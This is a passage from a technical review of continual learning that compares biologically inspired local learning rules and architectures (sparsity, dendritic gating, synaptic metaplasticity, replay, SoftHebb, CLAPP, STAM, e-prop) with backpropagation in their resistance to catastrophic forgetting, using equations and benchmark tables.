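The fruit fly's sense of smell works at about this second level. Roughly 50 kinds of input neuron feed about 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which samples a handful of the inputs, and inhibition silences all but the most active 5%. An odour therefore activates about 100 Kenyon cells, and two unrelated odours share about five. In 2023, Yang Shen, Sanjoy Dasgupta and Saket Navlakha turned this circuit into a classifier. Its first layer is fixed. In the second, the weight from Kenyon cell $i$, with activity $h_i$, to output $j$ changes by

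$$\Delta w_{ij} = \begin{cases}\beta\,h_i & \text{if } j \text{ is the correct class}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ is a learning rate. The older perceptron rule also weakens the connections to any class that wrongly won, which may be an old class that shares a few cells with the new one. The fly rule leaves those connections alone. Shen and colleagues proved that the two layers reduce forgetting compared with the perceptron, and their classifier outperformed other brain-inspired methods on image benchmarks. The comparison covered only two-layer networks, though, and a fixed first layer cannot learn features that suit the images.

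Sparsity can also help networks trained by backpropagation. In *A Study of Biologically Plausible Neural Network*, Sarfraz, Arani and Zonooz (2023) varied how many neurons in each hidden layer could pass on a signal. Their networks also received information about the current task. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, after 20 tasks. In one sequence, each task shuffles the pixels of the digits in a new way. In the other, each task rotates the digits by a further 8 degrees.

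| Active neurons | Permuted digits | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.4 | 48.8 |
| 10% | 84.3 | 48.0 |
| 20% | 63.8 | 48.7 |
| 50% | 20.8 | 47.7 |

Separate groups of neurons prevent interference between the permuted tasks with no drawback, because those tasks have nothing in common. Neighbouring rotated tasks are similar, so a network that separates them cannot reuse features from one to the next. Some of the improvement on permuted digits also comes from fixing a weakness of this particular design, since an ordinary network without any of these mechanisms reached 65.2%.

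Sparsity doesn't always help by itself. Deep Feedback Control, an alternative to backpropagation, feeds the output error into the hidden layers until the output reaches its target. Each neuron then learns to produce the resulting activity without the feedback. A sparse version silences the less active neurons and changes only the forward weights into the others. On Split-MNIST, with 20 units in each hidden layer, this separated the codes for different digits but barely improved accuracy, probably because neurons kept dropping in and out of the active group, so similar images had no consistent code.

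Adding connections within each layer, which use a Hebbian-type rule to learn which neurons should be active together, solved this. These connections also did little without sparsity, but the combination beat ordinary backpropagation in both the domain- and class-incremental scenarios, and it received no signal when the task changed. Its advantage persisted across many learning rates and when every network had to reach a given accuracy before moving on, so it didn't come simply from learning less. However, EWC did better when the sequence switched from digits to clothing. The simulations also copied the feedback weights from the network's exact derivatives, so the results are weak evidence for a fully local rule.

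In real brains, inhibition controls how many neurons respond, and it can both help and harm memory. *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability* (Marcos, 2026) reports experiments on mice and a computational model of the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Reducing inhibition while the mice encoded overlapping experiences helped them tell those experiences apart later, but it also made memories more vulnerable to interference when there were many. Increasing inhibition stabilised the memories but made similar experiences indistinguishable. These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory, in which more inhibition makes neural codes sparser and therefore more distinct.

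### Gating by dendrites and context

Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory neurons in the cortex, receive inputs on many branches called dendrites. These branches can respond separately, whereas a standard artificial neuron adds up all its inputs together. Some branches carry information about the animal's situation, so a neuron could take part in one task but not another.

Sarfraz and colleagues gave each excitatory hidden neuron several artificial dendritic segments. Segment $j$ has weights $u_j$ and receives a context vector $c$. The segment that responds most strongly, whether positively or negatively, scales the neuron's ordinary input $z$:

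$$h = \text{k-WTA}\left(z\cdot\sigma(u_{\kappa}^{\top}c)\right), \qquad \kappa = \arg\max_j\,\lvert u_j^{\top}c\rvert$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and k-WTA keeps the $k$ most active neurons in the layer and sets the others to zero. A neuron keeps 98% of its signal if its winning segment's response is 4, but only 2% if the response is −4, in which case k-WTA will normally set it to zero.

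The context vector is the average of the task's training images. At test time the network compares an image with the stored averages and uses the closest one, so it doesn't need a task label. Training still requires a marker at the start of each task, when the network calculates the new average, and an unlabelled stream has no such markers.

Sarfraz and colleagues then added other mechanisms to the gated network one at a time. These are the average accuracies in per cent. All the gated networks had 5% of their neurons active.

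| Network | Rotated digits, 20 tasks | Permuted digits, 20 tasks | Split-MNIST, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 51.9 | 65.2 | 19.8 |
| Dendritic gating | 48.2 | 91.7 | 20.0 |
| Gating with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons (base) | 48.8 | 92.4 | 19.8 |
| Base + Hebbian update of the gates | 48.9 | 92.6 | 19.9 |
| Base + dropout of previously busy neurons | 51.1 | 93.2 | 38.5 |
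| Base + synaptic consolidation | 65.0 | 95.4 | 27.3 |
| Base + replay | 83.5 | 94.3 | 86.9 |
| Base + replay and stored outputs | 89.4 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| All mechanisms | 91.3 | 96.5 | 89.9 |
| Joint-training ceiling | 98.2 | 97.6 | 94.5 |

Gating adds more than 26 points on permuted digits, where the average image of each task is easy to recognise. On rotated digits, where neighbouring averages look alike, the gated network is slightly worse than an ordinary one. Gating has no effect in the class-incremental test. Even on permuted digits, it depends on sparsity. With half its neurons active, the gated network scored only 20.8%. The added segments also make the network large. With 20 tasks, the version with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons has nearly 64 million parameters.

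The Hebbian update, which strengthens the link between the context and the winning segment, is the most obviously brain-like learning rule in the table, but it has almost no effect. Dropout of busy neurons is more useful. It counts how often each neuron was active in earlier tasks and tends to silence the busiest ones during new training, which pushes each task towards different neurons. This nearly doubled class-incremental accuracy to 38.5%, which is still far below the ceiling.

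A more detailed biological model gates learning instead of activity. Sebastian Onasch, Christoph Miehl and colleagues describe it in *Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity* (*Neuron*, August 2026). They study neuronal assemblies, which are groups of strongly connected neurons that become active together and may store a concept. One neuron can belong to several assemblies, so learning a new assembly could damage the connections of an old one.

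In the model, each excitatory neuron has several branches, and the synapses on a branch change according to its local voltage. Miehl (2025) explains that the balance of excitation and inhibition on a branch sets the direction and size of the change. An inhibitory population can therefore block learning on most branches and allow it on one. A different context allows learning on a different branch, where the neuron can join a new assembly while its other branches keep their old connections.

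Miehl describes a recurrent network of 400 such neurons that learned stable assemblies in this way. Connected areas could then learn to pass assemblies on or associate them without erasing earlier ones. In one task the model had to recognise letters and numbers from sights and sounds. *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary by SyNergy, the Munich research cluster involved in the work, reports that assemblies tied to a context separated stimuli too similar to tell apart by sight alone.

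The experiments show that known parts of neurons could protect memories, but not that they actually do so. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent 'catastrophic forgetting'* (2026) notes that the mechanism still needs experimental confirmation. The model also assumes that inhibitory neurons already represent the context. A related preprint, *Dendritic excitatory-inhibitory balance and branch-specific gating enable selective recall of associative memories*, proposes a winner-take-all circuit that selects the right set of memories by itself, at least during recall.

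Some evidence suggests that brains share neurons between memories instead of keeping them fully separate. NYU Langone Health's *Findings May Offer Blueprint for Smarter, More Flexible AI Systems* describes a mouse study in which about one in four memory cells in the hippocampus acted as a shared hub linking incoming and outgoing signals. If hub cells take part in many memories, protection has to work at a finer scale than giving each memory its own cells, and dendritic branches are one candidate.

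### Synapses that stiffen with use

EWC borrows the idea that important synapses become harder to change. A Bayesian synapse, which represents its weight as an estimate with a degree of uncertainty, gives a simple account of how this could happen. Let the estimate be $\mu$ with variance $v$, and let new evidence suggest the value $m$ with variance $r$. Combining the two gives

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{v}{v+r}\,(m-\mu), \qquad \frac{1}{v} \leftarrow \frac{1}{v}+\frac{1}{r}$$

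If both variances start at 1, the first piece of evidence moves the weight halfway to the suggested value. The second moves it a third of the way and the tenth one-eleventh. The synapse becomes harder to change without anyone marking the end of a task, but the steps keep shrinking, and eventually the network can't learn. Discarding a tenth of the accumulated certainty ($1/v$) before each update prevents this, because the step size then levels off at one-tenth.

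Researchers at French laboratories including the Centre for Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies have developed a method based on this idea, called metaplasticity from synaptic uncertainty (MESU). *Apprentissage continu des IA* (2026), a text from the French national research centre CNRS, describes how MESU stores an uncertainty estimate for each connection, adjusts the connection's learning speed accordingly and gradually forgets less relevant data. MESU still uses backpropagation but changes how far each weight moves. It reduced both forgetting and rigidity in tests on animal photographs, permuted digits and a sequence of new objects. It also outperformed methods that consolidate weights or explicitly separate tasks.

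Consolidation is most useful when the tasks share the same labels. In the network of Sarfraz and colleagues, it raised accuracy on rotated digits from 48.8% to 65.0%, but on class-incremental Split-MNIST only from 19.8% to 27.3%. Their version takes into account that small changes to inhibitory connections affect a layer's output more than equal changes to excitatory ones. Standard versions do even worse on class-incremental Split-MNIST. *SpaceNet* (2020) lists about 20% for two weight penalties other than EWC, which scores about the same.

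A synapse's resistance to change can also vary from moment to moment. In neuromodulated plasticity, a chemical signal such as dopamine, or its artificial equivalent, strengthens or weakens learning at many synapses. *Neuromodulated Neural Architectures with Local Error Signals for Memory-Constrained Online Continual Learning* (2020) combined this with local error signals in a shallow network that saw each task once. Without task labels or replay, the network outperformed several methods that store old examples.

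Madireddy and colleagues extended the approach in *Improving Performance in Continual Learning Tasks using Bio-Inspired Architectures* (2023). They also added some of its design features to continual-learning methods that use backpropagation, and those methods became more accurate too, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on the local errors. Their comparison also shows that a simple benchmark can make consolidation look more effective than it is on harder tasks. In the task-incremental scenario, online EWC, a version that keeps one running estimate of importance, scored 98.5% on Split-MNIST, while A-GEM, a method that stores old examples, scored 99.2%. On Split-CIFAR-100, online EWC scored 20.2% and A-GEM scored 38.4%.

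Real synapses can also stabilise with experience. MIT's *Finding some stability in adaptable brains* describes synapses in mice that stabilise after the animals begin to see. In mice that spent their first weeks in darkness, these synapses never stabilised. This example concerns development more than the learning of successive tasks.

### Fast and slow memory

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids forgetting by having two learning systems. The hippocampus stores individual experiences quickly, in sparse codes that overlap little. The neocortex learns slowly and extracts what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus replays new experiences so that the neocortex can learn them interleaved with old ones. This theory of complementary learning systems also explains why damage to the hippocampus can erase recent memories while sparing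 much older ones.

McClelland and colleagues demonstrated catastrophic forgetting with a backpropagation network that knew basic facts about several animals and plants. They then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims but does not fly. When they trained the network only on the penguin, it learned quickly, but its knowledge of other animals got worse. When they mixed penguin facts with the earlier material, using the same learning rule, the network learned more slowly and forgot little. UC Irvine's *Solving Algorithm 'Amnesia' Reveals Clues to How We Learn* also describes forgetting as a result of introducing new knowledge too fast.

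Replay was the most effective single addition in the experiments of Sarfraz and colleagues. It raised accuracy on rotated digits from 48.8% to 83.5% and on class-incremental Split-MNIST from 19.8% to 86.9%. Storing the network's earlier outputs and penalising departures from them raised Split-MNIST accuracy further, to 89.6%. Adding every other mechanism brought it to 89.9%, a difference within the variation between runs. Replay made little difference on permuted digits, where gating and sparsity had already prevented most of the interference.

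Replay matters most in the class-incremental test because it lets the network compare digits from different tasks, which sparse codes and synapses that resist change do not. The local networks in the July 2026 benchmark depended on replay for the same reason.

A brain cannot store exact copies of its past inputs, so it would have to generate what it replays. In *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2018) built the generator into the classifier by adding backward connections that produce imitation inputs. This shortened training considerably compared with using a separate generator, with little or no loss of accuracy. The resulting network resembles cortex more closely because signals run in both directions, but it still learns by backpropagation.

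Recordings from animals support part of the theory. Neuroscience News reports that the hub cells in the mouse hippocampus stay active during sleep and replay waking patterns in brief bursts called sharp-wave ripples. *Forgetting in Brains and Machines*, a lecture by van de Ven (2026), presents an analysis of 43 blocks of recordings showing that a cell assembly's replay predicts how well the assembly reappears later. This correlation links replay to keeping a memory, but it cannot establish that replay protects old memories from new ones.

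### Predictive coding with a task selector

In the system that Ororbia and colleagues introduced in 2019 and published in final form in 2022, a second neural system learns to direct the sparse predictive coding network. Its role is loosely modelled on the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. For each task, it provides a context that favours some neurons over others.

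The system learned from a stream of examples in tests that included Split-MNIST and Split Fashion-MNIST. It forgot less than standard networks and did better than a range of continual-learning methods, including some that store examples.

The comparison changes the learning rule, the sparsity and the task selection together. Sarfraz and colleagues obtained strong protection on permuted digits from sparsity and task selection in networks that don't depend on predictive coding. Testing a backpropagation network with the same selector and the same competition would isolate the effect of the local rule. Until somebody runs that experiment, the comparison shows only that predictive coding is compatible with these protections, which is useful for anyone who wants a local system for other reasons.

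### CMP, a local system for text

CMP (Cognitive Memory Primitive), developed by researchers at the company Arkadhi, predicts text one byte (usually one letter or punctuation mark) at a time. It combines sparse codes, a fast and a slow memory, and a form of synaptic stiffening, without replay. In *The Art of Not Forgetting*, Atmuri and Bhogarajula (2026) describe its parts as established techniques but present the combination and the stiffening method as new.

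For each pair of neighbouring bytes, CMP looks up two random vectors, multiplies them entry by entry, and keeps the 64 largest of the 1,024 results:

$$z_t = \text{normalize}\left(\text{k-WTA}\left(E_L[x_{t-1}]\odot E_R[x_t]\right)\right)$$

The tables $E_L$ and $E_R$ never change. CMP compares the code $z_t$ with a buffer of 64 stored codes and updates a slot only if the match is close enough. Codes that keep matching move into a slower register with 256 slots. Another stage builds a coarser code from successive pairs and predicts $z_t$ from it. CMP keeps the prediction error as another signal. A linear readout then adds up all the signals to predict the next byte.

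The readout learns by the delta rule, as the last layer of a backpropagation network does. But CMP sends no error back past the readout, so the prediction task never changes CMP's features.

The stiffening mechanism measures how far each group of readout weights has moved, on average, in each completed domain. It adds these movements up to give $I$ and scales later updates:

$$\Delta W \leftarrow \frac{\Delta W}{1+\lambda I}$$

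With $\lambda = 5$, the published setting, an average movement of 0.1 per domain would shrink updates to two-thirds of their original size after one domain and to one-eighth after 14. Unlike EWC, which can protect one weight and leave its neighbour free to change, this mechanism applies the same factor to every weight in a group, so it behaves much like a learning rate that falls during training.

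In the main test, CMP and a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, learned 15 kinds of text in sequence, including Wikipedia, Shakespeare, program code and Hindi. Each model had about 6.5 million parameters. Performance was measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode the next byte using the model's predictions, so lower is better. Backward transfer is the average increase in bits per byte on each kind of text between the end of training on it and the end of the whole sequence. Higher therefore means more forgetting, the reverse of the usual version based on accuracy. Backward transfer was +0.148 for CMP, +2.246 for the Transformer with online EWC and +2.790 for the Transformer without protection.

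### Did CMP forget less because it learned less?

CMP learned less than the Transformer. Atmuri and Bhogarajula report about 3.1 to 3.3 bits per byte for CMP on individual domains and say that the Transformer does substantially better, but they don't give its figure. CMP does learn something, since in replicated runs on less data it scored 0.41 to 1.22 bits per byte better than a table that predicts each byte from only the previous one.

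A rough calculation suggests that limited learning is not the whole explanation. Adding CMP's backward transfer to its initial scores gives about 3.2 to 3.4 bits per byte on old domains at the end. To match that, the Transformer with EWC would have needed to score about 1.0 to 1.2 just after learning each domain, which would be extraordinary for such a small model trained on 3.8 million bytes. If the published figures are right, CMP probably ended with better predictions on the old texts, even though its initial predictions were worse.

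The size of the gap is less reliable. Backward transfer depends on the model's state after the last domain, and the list of domains ends with Hindi. If that is also the training order, the final test came just after the Transformer had adjusted all its weights to a different script. Confident mistakes raise bits per byte sharply, since a byte assigned a probability of one in a thousand contributes about 10 bits, compared with 8 for a uniform guess. CMP also has a table with separate weights for each previous byte, so training on Hindi hardly changes the entries for English letters. The delta rule protects memories of non-overlapping inputs in the same way.

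CMP's fixed input features probably also protect old memories. They can't drift, so forgetting can happen in fewer places. Folchini's experiments with direct feedback alignment showed that freezing the hidden layers of a backpropagation network also reduces forgetting. Atmuri and Bhogarajula credit CMP's stiffening mechanism with the result, but they don't compare CMP with a version that lacks this mechanism or with a frozen-feature network trained by gradient descent.

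The replication is also weaker than it first appears. Three runs with different random seeds gave an average backward transfer of +0.241 with very little variation, but they used only 150,000 bytes of data. The Transformer overfitted on so little data, so Atmuri and Bhogarajula used 3.8 million bytes for the comparison, where they report a single figure for each system. CMP's backward transfer ranged from +0.24 to +0.44 across three orderings of five domains. One of those results, +0.2353, is identical to a result reported for all 15 domains, which may be a reporting error.

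CMP had no measurable advantage over a version with dense codes on Split-MNIST. Both versions predicted the next byte in images converted to byte sequences and did not classify digits, so their scores are not comparable with Split-MNIST classification accuracies. Backward transfer was −0.0207 for CMP and −0.0211 for the dense version, which means both improved slightly on old digits. Because neither version forgot, the test cannot show that sparsity prevents forgetting.

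Attempts to close the accuracy gap have not worked so far. An earlier locally trained design from the same company reached about 2.5 bits per byte on single domains, but adding its deeper layers to CMP worsened CMP's score from 3.27 to 3.48. Atmuri and Bhogarajula suspect that the dense codes from those layers disrupt a memory designed for sparse ones, though they haven't tested this. Their code is available only on request.

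In an earlier paper also titled *The Art of Not Forgetting*, Atmuri, Kumar and Bhogarajula (2026) drew a much broader conclusion from the same central result. They set out to test whether forgetting is "a structural consequence of how backpropagation assigns credit", and concluded that local, sparse learning without backpropagation resists forgetting better than backpropagation with its standard fix. The later paper says it does not aim to blame backpropagation alone. It credits the combination of sparse codes, local learning and persistent memory, and leaves their separate contributions to future work.

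## Can local rules learn from an unlabelled stream in real time?

CMP needs no human labels, because the next byte of the text gives the correct answer for each prediction. But its texts arrived in blocks, and its stiffening mechanism needed a signal when each block ended. A system that learned from raw experience, as animals do, would have to learn without labels, learn from ordered data that it sees only once, and finish each update before the next input arrives. Most experiments with local rules test only one of these abilities.

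### Features from soft competition

The simplest form of competitive Hebbian learning produces poor features. In *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) trained one layer of winner-take-all neurons on CIFAR-10. A classifier using that layer's output reached 62.7% accuracy, slightly below the 63.9% it reached with random, untrained hidden weights. Adding more winner-take-all layers did not help.

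Their alternative is SoftHebb, the softer form of competition. If $u_k$ is the total weighted input to neuron $k$, its share of the layer's response is

$$y_k = \frac{e^{u_k/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{u_l/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how soft the competition is. With a temperature of 1, three neurons with inputs of 2, 1 and 0 get shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With a temperature of 0.2, the strongest gets more than 0.99, which is nearly winner-take-all. Each weight then changes by

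$$\Delta w_{ik} = \eta\,y_k\,(x_i - u_k\,w_{ik})$$

This is Oja's rule with the factor in front changed from the neuron's raw output to its share of the response. For a neuron with positive input, it also stabilises the weight vector by bringing its length to one. Journé and colleagues also reversed the sign of the update for every neuron except the strongest, so the weight vectors of the others move away from the input. This produced more varied features and higher accuracy.

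*SoftHebb* (2021), which introduced the method, explains why it should learn something useful. Each neuron represents one possible hidden cause of the input, and its share is the estimated probability that this cause produced the input. Learning improves the network's model of how the data arise. Under certain assumptions, this also lowers the classification loss, even though the rule uses no labels.

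SoftHebb works in several layers if each layer has four times as many neurons as the one before. On CIFAR-10, a SoftHebb network with three hidden layers reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for the same network trained by backpropagation. On STL-10, a set of mostly unlabelled photographs, SoftHebb reached 76.2% and backpropagation 74.5%. Backpropagation did worse there because it could use only the few labelled images. Much of SoftHebb's accuracy comes from the network's structure, though, since random hidden weights gave 68.2%.

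Journé and colleagues train the last layer, a linear classifier, on labelled images after the hidden layers have finished learning, with 50 passes through the data for CIFAR-10 and 100 for STL-10. Each hidden layer needs only one pass, but it finishes learning before the next one starts. A deep SoftHebb network therefore needs the same images again for each layer, and in a real stream they would no longer be available.

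The fast convergence comes from a learning rate that falls to zero as a neuron's weight vector approaches length one. This suits a fixed dataset better than an endless stream, because a neuron cannot adapt to new inputs once its learning rate reaches zero.

### Features from prediction

The order of natural experience contains information. Successive views usually show the same object, so a network can learn which views belong together by predicting its own next response. Such methods are *self-supervised*, meaning that their targets come from the data.

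Illing, Ventura and colleagues (2020), in *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions*, built a local version called CLAPP. It relies on the eye's rapid shifts of gaze, or saccades. While the gaze stays on one object, a layer's activity should predict its activity a moment later, and after a saccade it should not. With $z_t$ as the layer's activity at time $t$, the layer computes a score for how well the two match:

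$$q_t = z_t^{\top}W^{\text{pred}}z_{t-1}, \qquad L_t = \max(0,\; 1 - s_t\,q_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is +1 if the gaze stayed still and −1 after a saccade. A score of 0.4 during a steady gaze gives a loss of 0.6, so the weights change to raise it. The same score after a saccade gives a loss of 1.4, and the weights change to lower it. If the score is above 1 during a steady gaze, or below −1 after a saccade, nothing changes. The weight from input $i$ to neuron $j$ follows

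$$\Delta w_{ji} = \gamma_t\,\left(W^{\text{pred}}z_{t-1}\right)_j\,\rho'(a_j)\,x_i$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's summed input and $\rho'$ the slope of its response. The factor $\gamma_t$ is positive, negative or zero, and is the same for the whole layer. It combines the saccade signal with whether the layer had already classified the moment correctly. The prediction arrives through the neuron's dendrites and affects its learning but not its activity. A matching update for the earlier activity uses separate connections, which avoids weight transport.

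Illing and colleagues simulated a moving gaze by showing a six-layer network successive patches of one STL-10 photograph, then jumping to another. A linear classifier trained on the features CLAPP learned reached 73.6% accuracy, compared with 21.8% for an untrained network. Contrastive predictive coding, the backpropagation method on which CLAPP is based, reached 81.1%. This method is different from predictive coding. Most of the gap came from blocking the error signals between layers, which lowered accuracy by almost 5 percentage points. Processing one comparison at a time lowered it by about 1.2 points.

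A saccade signal that reverses the direction of learning throughout the network may be hard for a brain to implement. Halvagal and Zenke (2023), in *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, avoid it with latent predictive learning. For a neuron with activity $z$, recent average $\bar z$ and recent variance $v$, each weight follows

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt} = \eta\,x_j\,\rho'(a)\left(-\frac{dz}{dt} + \frac{\lambda}{v}\,(z-\bar z)\right)$$

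The first term in brackets opposes changes in the neuron's activity, so the neuron learns to respond similarly to consecutive inputs. Alone, this term would silence the neuron, making its activity predictable but uninformative about the input. The second term is Hebbian and pushes activity away from its average. Suppose activity has just risen from 0.5 to 0.8, its average is 0.4 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. With a variance of 0.2, the terms are −0.3 and +0.2, so the connections from active inputs weaken. With a variance of 0.1, the Hebbian term doubles to +0.4 and those connections strengthen. The rule therefore pushes a neuron whose activity has varied little to vary more. In deep networks, a third term prevents neurons in the same layer from all learning the same feature.

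Halvagal and Zenke showed what prediction adds by giving one neuron two inputs. One input indicated which of two clusters the data came from and rarely changed, while the other was noise. When the noise varied more than the cluster signal, the neuron learned to respond to the noise under Oja's rule, but still responded to the cluster signal under latent predictive learning.

On STL-10, the local version of latent predictive learning reached 63.2%, again with a linear classifier trained on labels. The same objective trained by backpropagation reached 72.5%, and a classifier on raw pixels reached 31.6%. Without the predictive term, accuracy fell to 27.0%. Destroying the temporal order of the inputs had a similar effect, so this rule depends on temporal order, which ordinary training removes.

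But neither method learned from a stream. CLAPP made 300 passes through its images, which took about four days on four graphics processors, and Illing and colleagues call it data- and compute-intensive. Latent predictive learning made 800 passes, in batches of image pairs. It could run online by using averages and variances from earlier inputs, but accuracy fell in tests with such outdated estimates. *Local learning is all you need* trained networks on natural video in up to 350 passes, with separate objectives for each level.

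Halvagal and Zenke also simulated a network of 125 spiking neurons, which communicate by brief pulses, as real neurons do. The network learned continuously from five groups of inputs. After about 28 hours of simulated time, it had picked out the two signals that varied slowly and suppressed shuffled versions of them. The network learned from an unlabelled stream, but the signals stayed the same throughout, so the simulation did not test whether learning new signals would make it forget old ones.

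### Ordered data, seen once

Gradient descent on shuffled data works because each example is, on average, representative of the whole dataset. In an ordered stream, the latest inputs may all come from one place or show one kind of object. Safa (2024), in *Continual Learning with Hebbian Plasticity in Sparse and Predictive Coding Networks*, points out that Hebbian rules and their counterpart for spiking neurons, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, also rely on representative examples.

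The STAM architecture tackles this problem directly. Smith, Baer and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Progressive Learning and the STAM Architecture*, require a learner to take unlabelled examples from a changing stream, see each one once, and neither store nor replay them. STAM cuts every image into overlapping patches of three sizes and compares each patch $x$ with a set of stored prototypes, called centroids. The nearest centroid $c$ moves a tenth of the way towards the patch:

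$$c \leftarrow c + 0.1\,(x - c)$$

This is the winner-take-all Hebbian rule. STAM's protection against forgetting comes from the way it manages its memory:

- If a patch is unusually far from every centroid, beyond the 95th percentile of such distances, it becomes a new centroid in a short-term memory. On MNIST this has room for 400 centroids per patch size.
- When that memory is full, STAM discards the centroid that has gone longest without a match.
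- After more than 30 matches, a centroid is copied into long-term memory, where it never changes again.

A stray mark soon disappears, while a stroke that keeps recurring in a new digit becomes permanent.

Smith and colleagues introduced two new classes in each phase and did not repeat them later. They compared STAM with two networks trained by backpropagation without labels, one to compress and reconstruct images and the other to recognise how far an image had been rotated. All three processed each unlabelled image once. The researchers used labelled examples only to link the learned features to classes.

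| Dataset | Images per phase | Labelled examples per class | STAM compared with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8,000 | 10 | Consistently more accurate |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8,000 | 100 | Slightly more accurate after the first phase |
| EMNIST (47 classes of letters and digits) | 2,000 | 10 | Consistently more accurate |

STAM kept recognising earlier classes without a major loss, although its average accuracy declined as the number of classes grew. It was less successful when Smith and colleagues grouped the images without labels. In that test, the rotation network did much better than STAM on house numbers.

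Further tests showed that freezing the long-term centroids prevented forgetting, since every version used the same local update. Without long-term memory, accuracy dropped clearly from the third phase onwards. When long-term centroids could keep learning, they came to represent new classes, and accuracy again fell sharply. The drawbacks of freezing are that long-term memory has no practical size limit and frozen features cannot improve. Extending the stream from 20,000 images to 60,000 brought little further accuracy.

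Safa describes another network that learns without labels, a spiking network by J. M. Allred and colleagues. It learned the MNIST digits one class at a time and kept more than 90% accuracy. Extra neurons, modelled on those that release dopamine, detect surprising inputs and temporarily raise the learning rate of selected neurons while the others stay fixed. Here too, limiting which weights could change protected earlier learning, and accuracy dropped severely without this control.

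Two papers from 2026 connect Hebbian learning with continual learning, but both still use labels. In *A Backpropagation-Free Feedback-Hebbian Network for Continual Learning Dynamics*, Li and Choa (2026) used a rule with a supervised term to teach a small network one association and then another, with ten rounds of 50 examples for each. During training on the second association, the output connections for the first lost more strength than they had gained. A trace of the first association remained in the feedback connections, but the network no longer produced the old answer. It maintained both associations only when they alternated during training.

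*RECAP* (Zhang, 2026) gives each class its own Hebbian template, built from the activity of a fixed random network. An example changes only the template for its class, so learning a new class cannot overwrite an old one. But choosing which template to update requires a label, which an unlabelled stream does not provide. The system misclassified 11.7% of clean MNIST digits. Zhang raises the possibility of online updating but does not test it on a stream.

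### Do the missing labels explain the gain?

Safa also reports a demonstration in which digits arrive one class at a time. A one-layer sparse coding network, which learns to reconstruct its input from a few active neurons, retained more than a one-layer linear network trained on labels. The networks differ in learning rule, sparsity and use of labels, so any of these could explain the result.

Whether a network trains with labels can greatly affect how much it forgets. *Representational Continuity for Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2021) compared supervised and unsupervised networks on sequences of tasks, using backpropagation for both. The unsupervised features were more resistant to forgetting on every dataset. Simply continuing to train without labels could beat several specialised continual-learning methods. The paper suggests that unsupervised training produces general-purpose features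 that remain useful when the task changes. Supervised training, by contrast, does nothing to preserve features that don't help to separate the current classes.

A local rule that learns without labels may therefore forget less than supervised backpropagation for reasons unrelated to locality. But learning without labels does not fully prevent forgetting. *Self-Supervised Models are Continual Learners* (Fini, Turrisi da Costa and colleagues, 2021) found that self-supervised networks became much less effective when the data came in sequence. Adding a small network that predicts the model's past representations from its current ones improved the representations, since it discourages the model from losing old information.

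Labels may not be the cause either. In a two-task experiment in *Revisiting Supervision for Continual Representation Learning* (2023), the supervised network, as usual, did well on the second task but forgot much of the first, while the self-supervised one kept more of the first and did worse on the second. But self-supervised methods usually place a small extra network between the features and the loss. When the supervised network had one too, it learned better features than the self-supervised networks.

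The amount of forgetting found also depends on the test. Experiments on unlabelled learning usually train a new classifier on the network's features after the sequence ends, whereas ordinary supervised tests use the network's original output layer. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) also trained new classifiers on the features of supervised networks. Even without a method to prevent forgetting, these features often lost little of the old information, sometimes no more than features trained with such a method. An output layer can fail completely while the layers below it still contain most of the old information, so comparing one network's features with another's outputs would make the first look far more resistant to forgetting than it is.

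A fair test would train a local rule and backpropagation on the same self-supervised objective and the same ordered stream, then give both the same new classifier. CLAPP and latent predictive learning have matching backpropagation versions, but their published comparisons measure accuracy after many passes through the data, not retention. STAM's experiment is closer to a fair test because the methods it was compared with also learned without labels and in a single pass. But only STAM had a frozen long-term memory, so its advantage does not show that the local update forgets less.

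### Learning without storing the past

A system that learns in real time cannot wait until the end of a sequence to update its weights. This is particularly difficult for recurrent networks, in which activity at one moment affects activity at the next. Backpropagation through time stores the network's past activity and carries errors back through it, so longer sequences require more memory.

An *eligibility trace* replaces that record with a running memory at each connection. Consider a unit whose activity $h_t$ keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of its previous value and adds a weighted input:

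$$h_t = \alpha\,h_{t-1} + w\,x_t$$

The effect of the weight on the current activity follows the same pattern:

$$e_t = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w} = \alpha\,e_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad \Delta w = -\eta\,\ell_t\,e_t$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the error signal that reaches the unit at time $t$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the only input is a pulse of 1 at the first step. The trace is then 1, 0.5 and 0.25 over the first three steps. If an error signal of 2 arrives at the third step, the weight changes by $-0.5\eta$. Backpropagation through time would give the same weight change, but this rule only needs to store one number per connection, the trace.

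In a full recurrent network, a weight also affects its own neuron indirectly, through other neurons. Tracking all these routes exactly requires one number for every combination of weight and neuron. With 100 fully connected neurons, that is a million numbers. E-prop, which Guillaume Bellec and colleagues published in 2020, ignores the routes through other neurons and keeps one trace per weight, or 10,000 in this example. Backpropagation through time would store 100,000 activities for a sequence of 1,000 steps, and more for a longer one.

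E-prop therefore gives up some accuracy to keep memory use from growing with time. Illing and colleagues used it to train the recurrent layer of a CLAPP network that recognises speech sounds. Accuracy was 3.1% lower than with backpropagation through time, whereas leaving out the recurrent layer lowered it by 9.3%, so the approximate updates preserved most of the layer's benefit. E-prop still needs an error signal from elsewhere. Its supervised form uses targets for this, but this network used CLAPP's local predictions instead.

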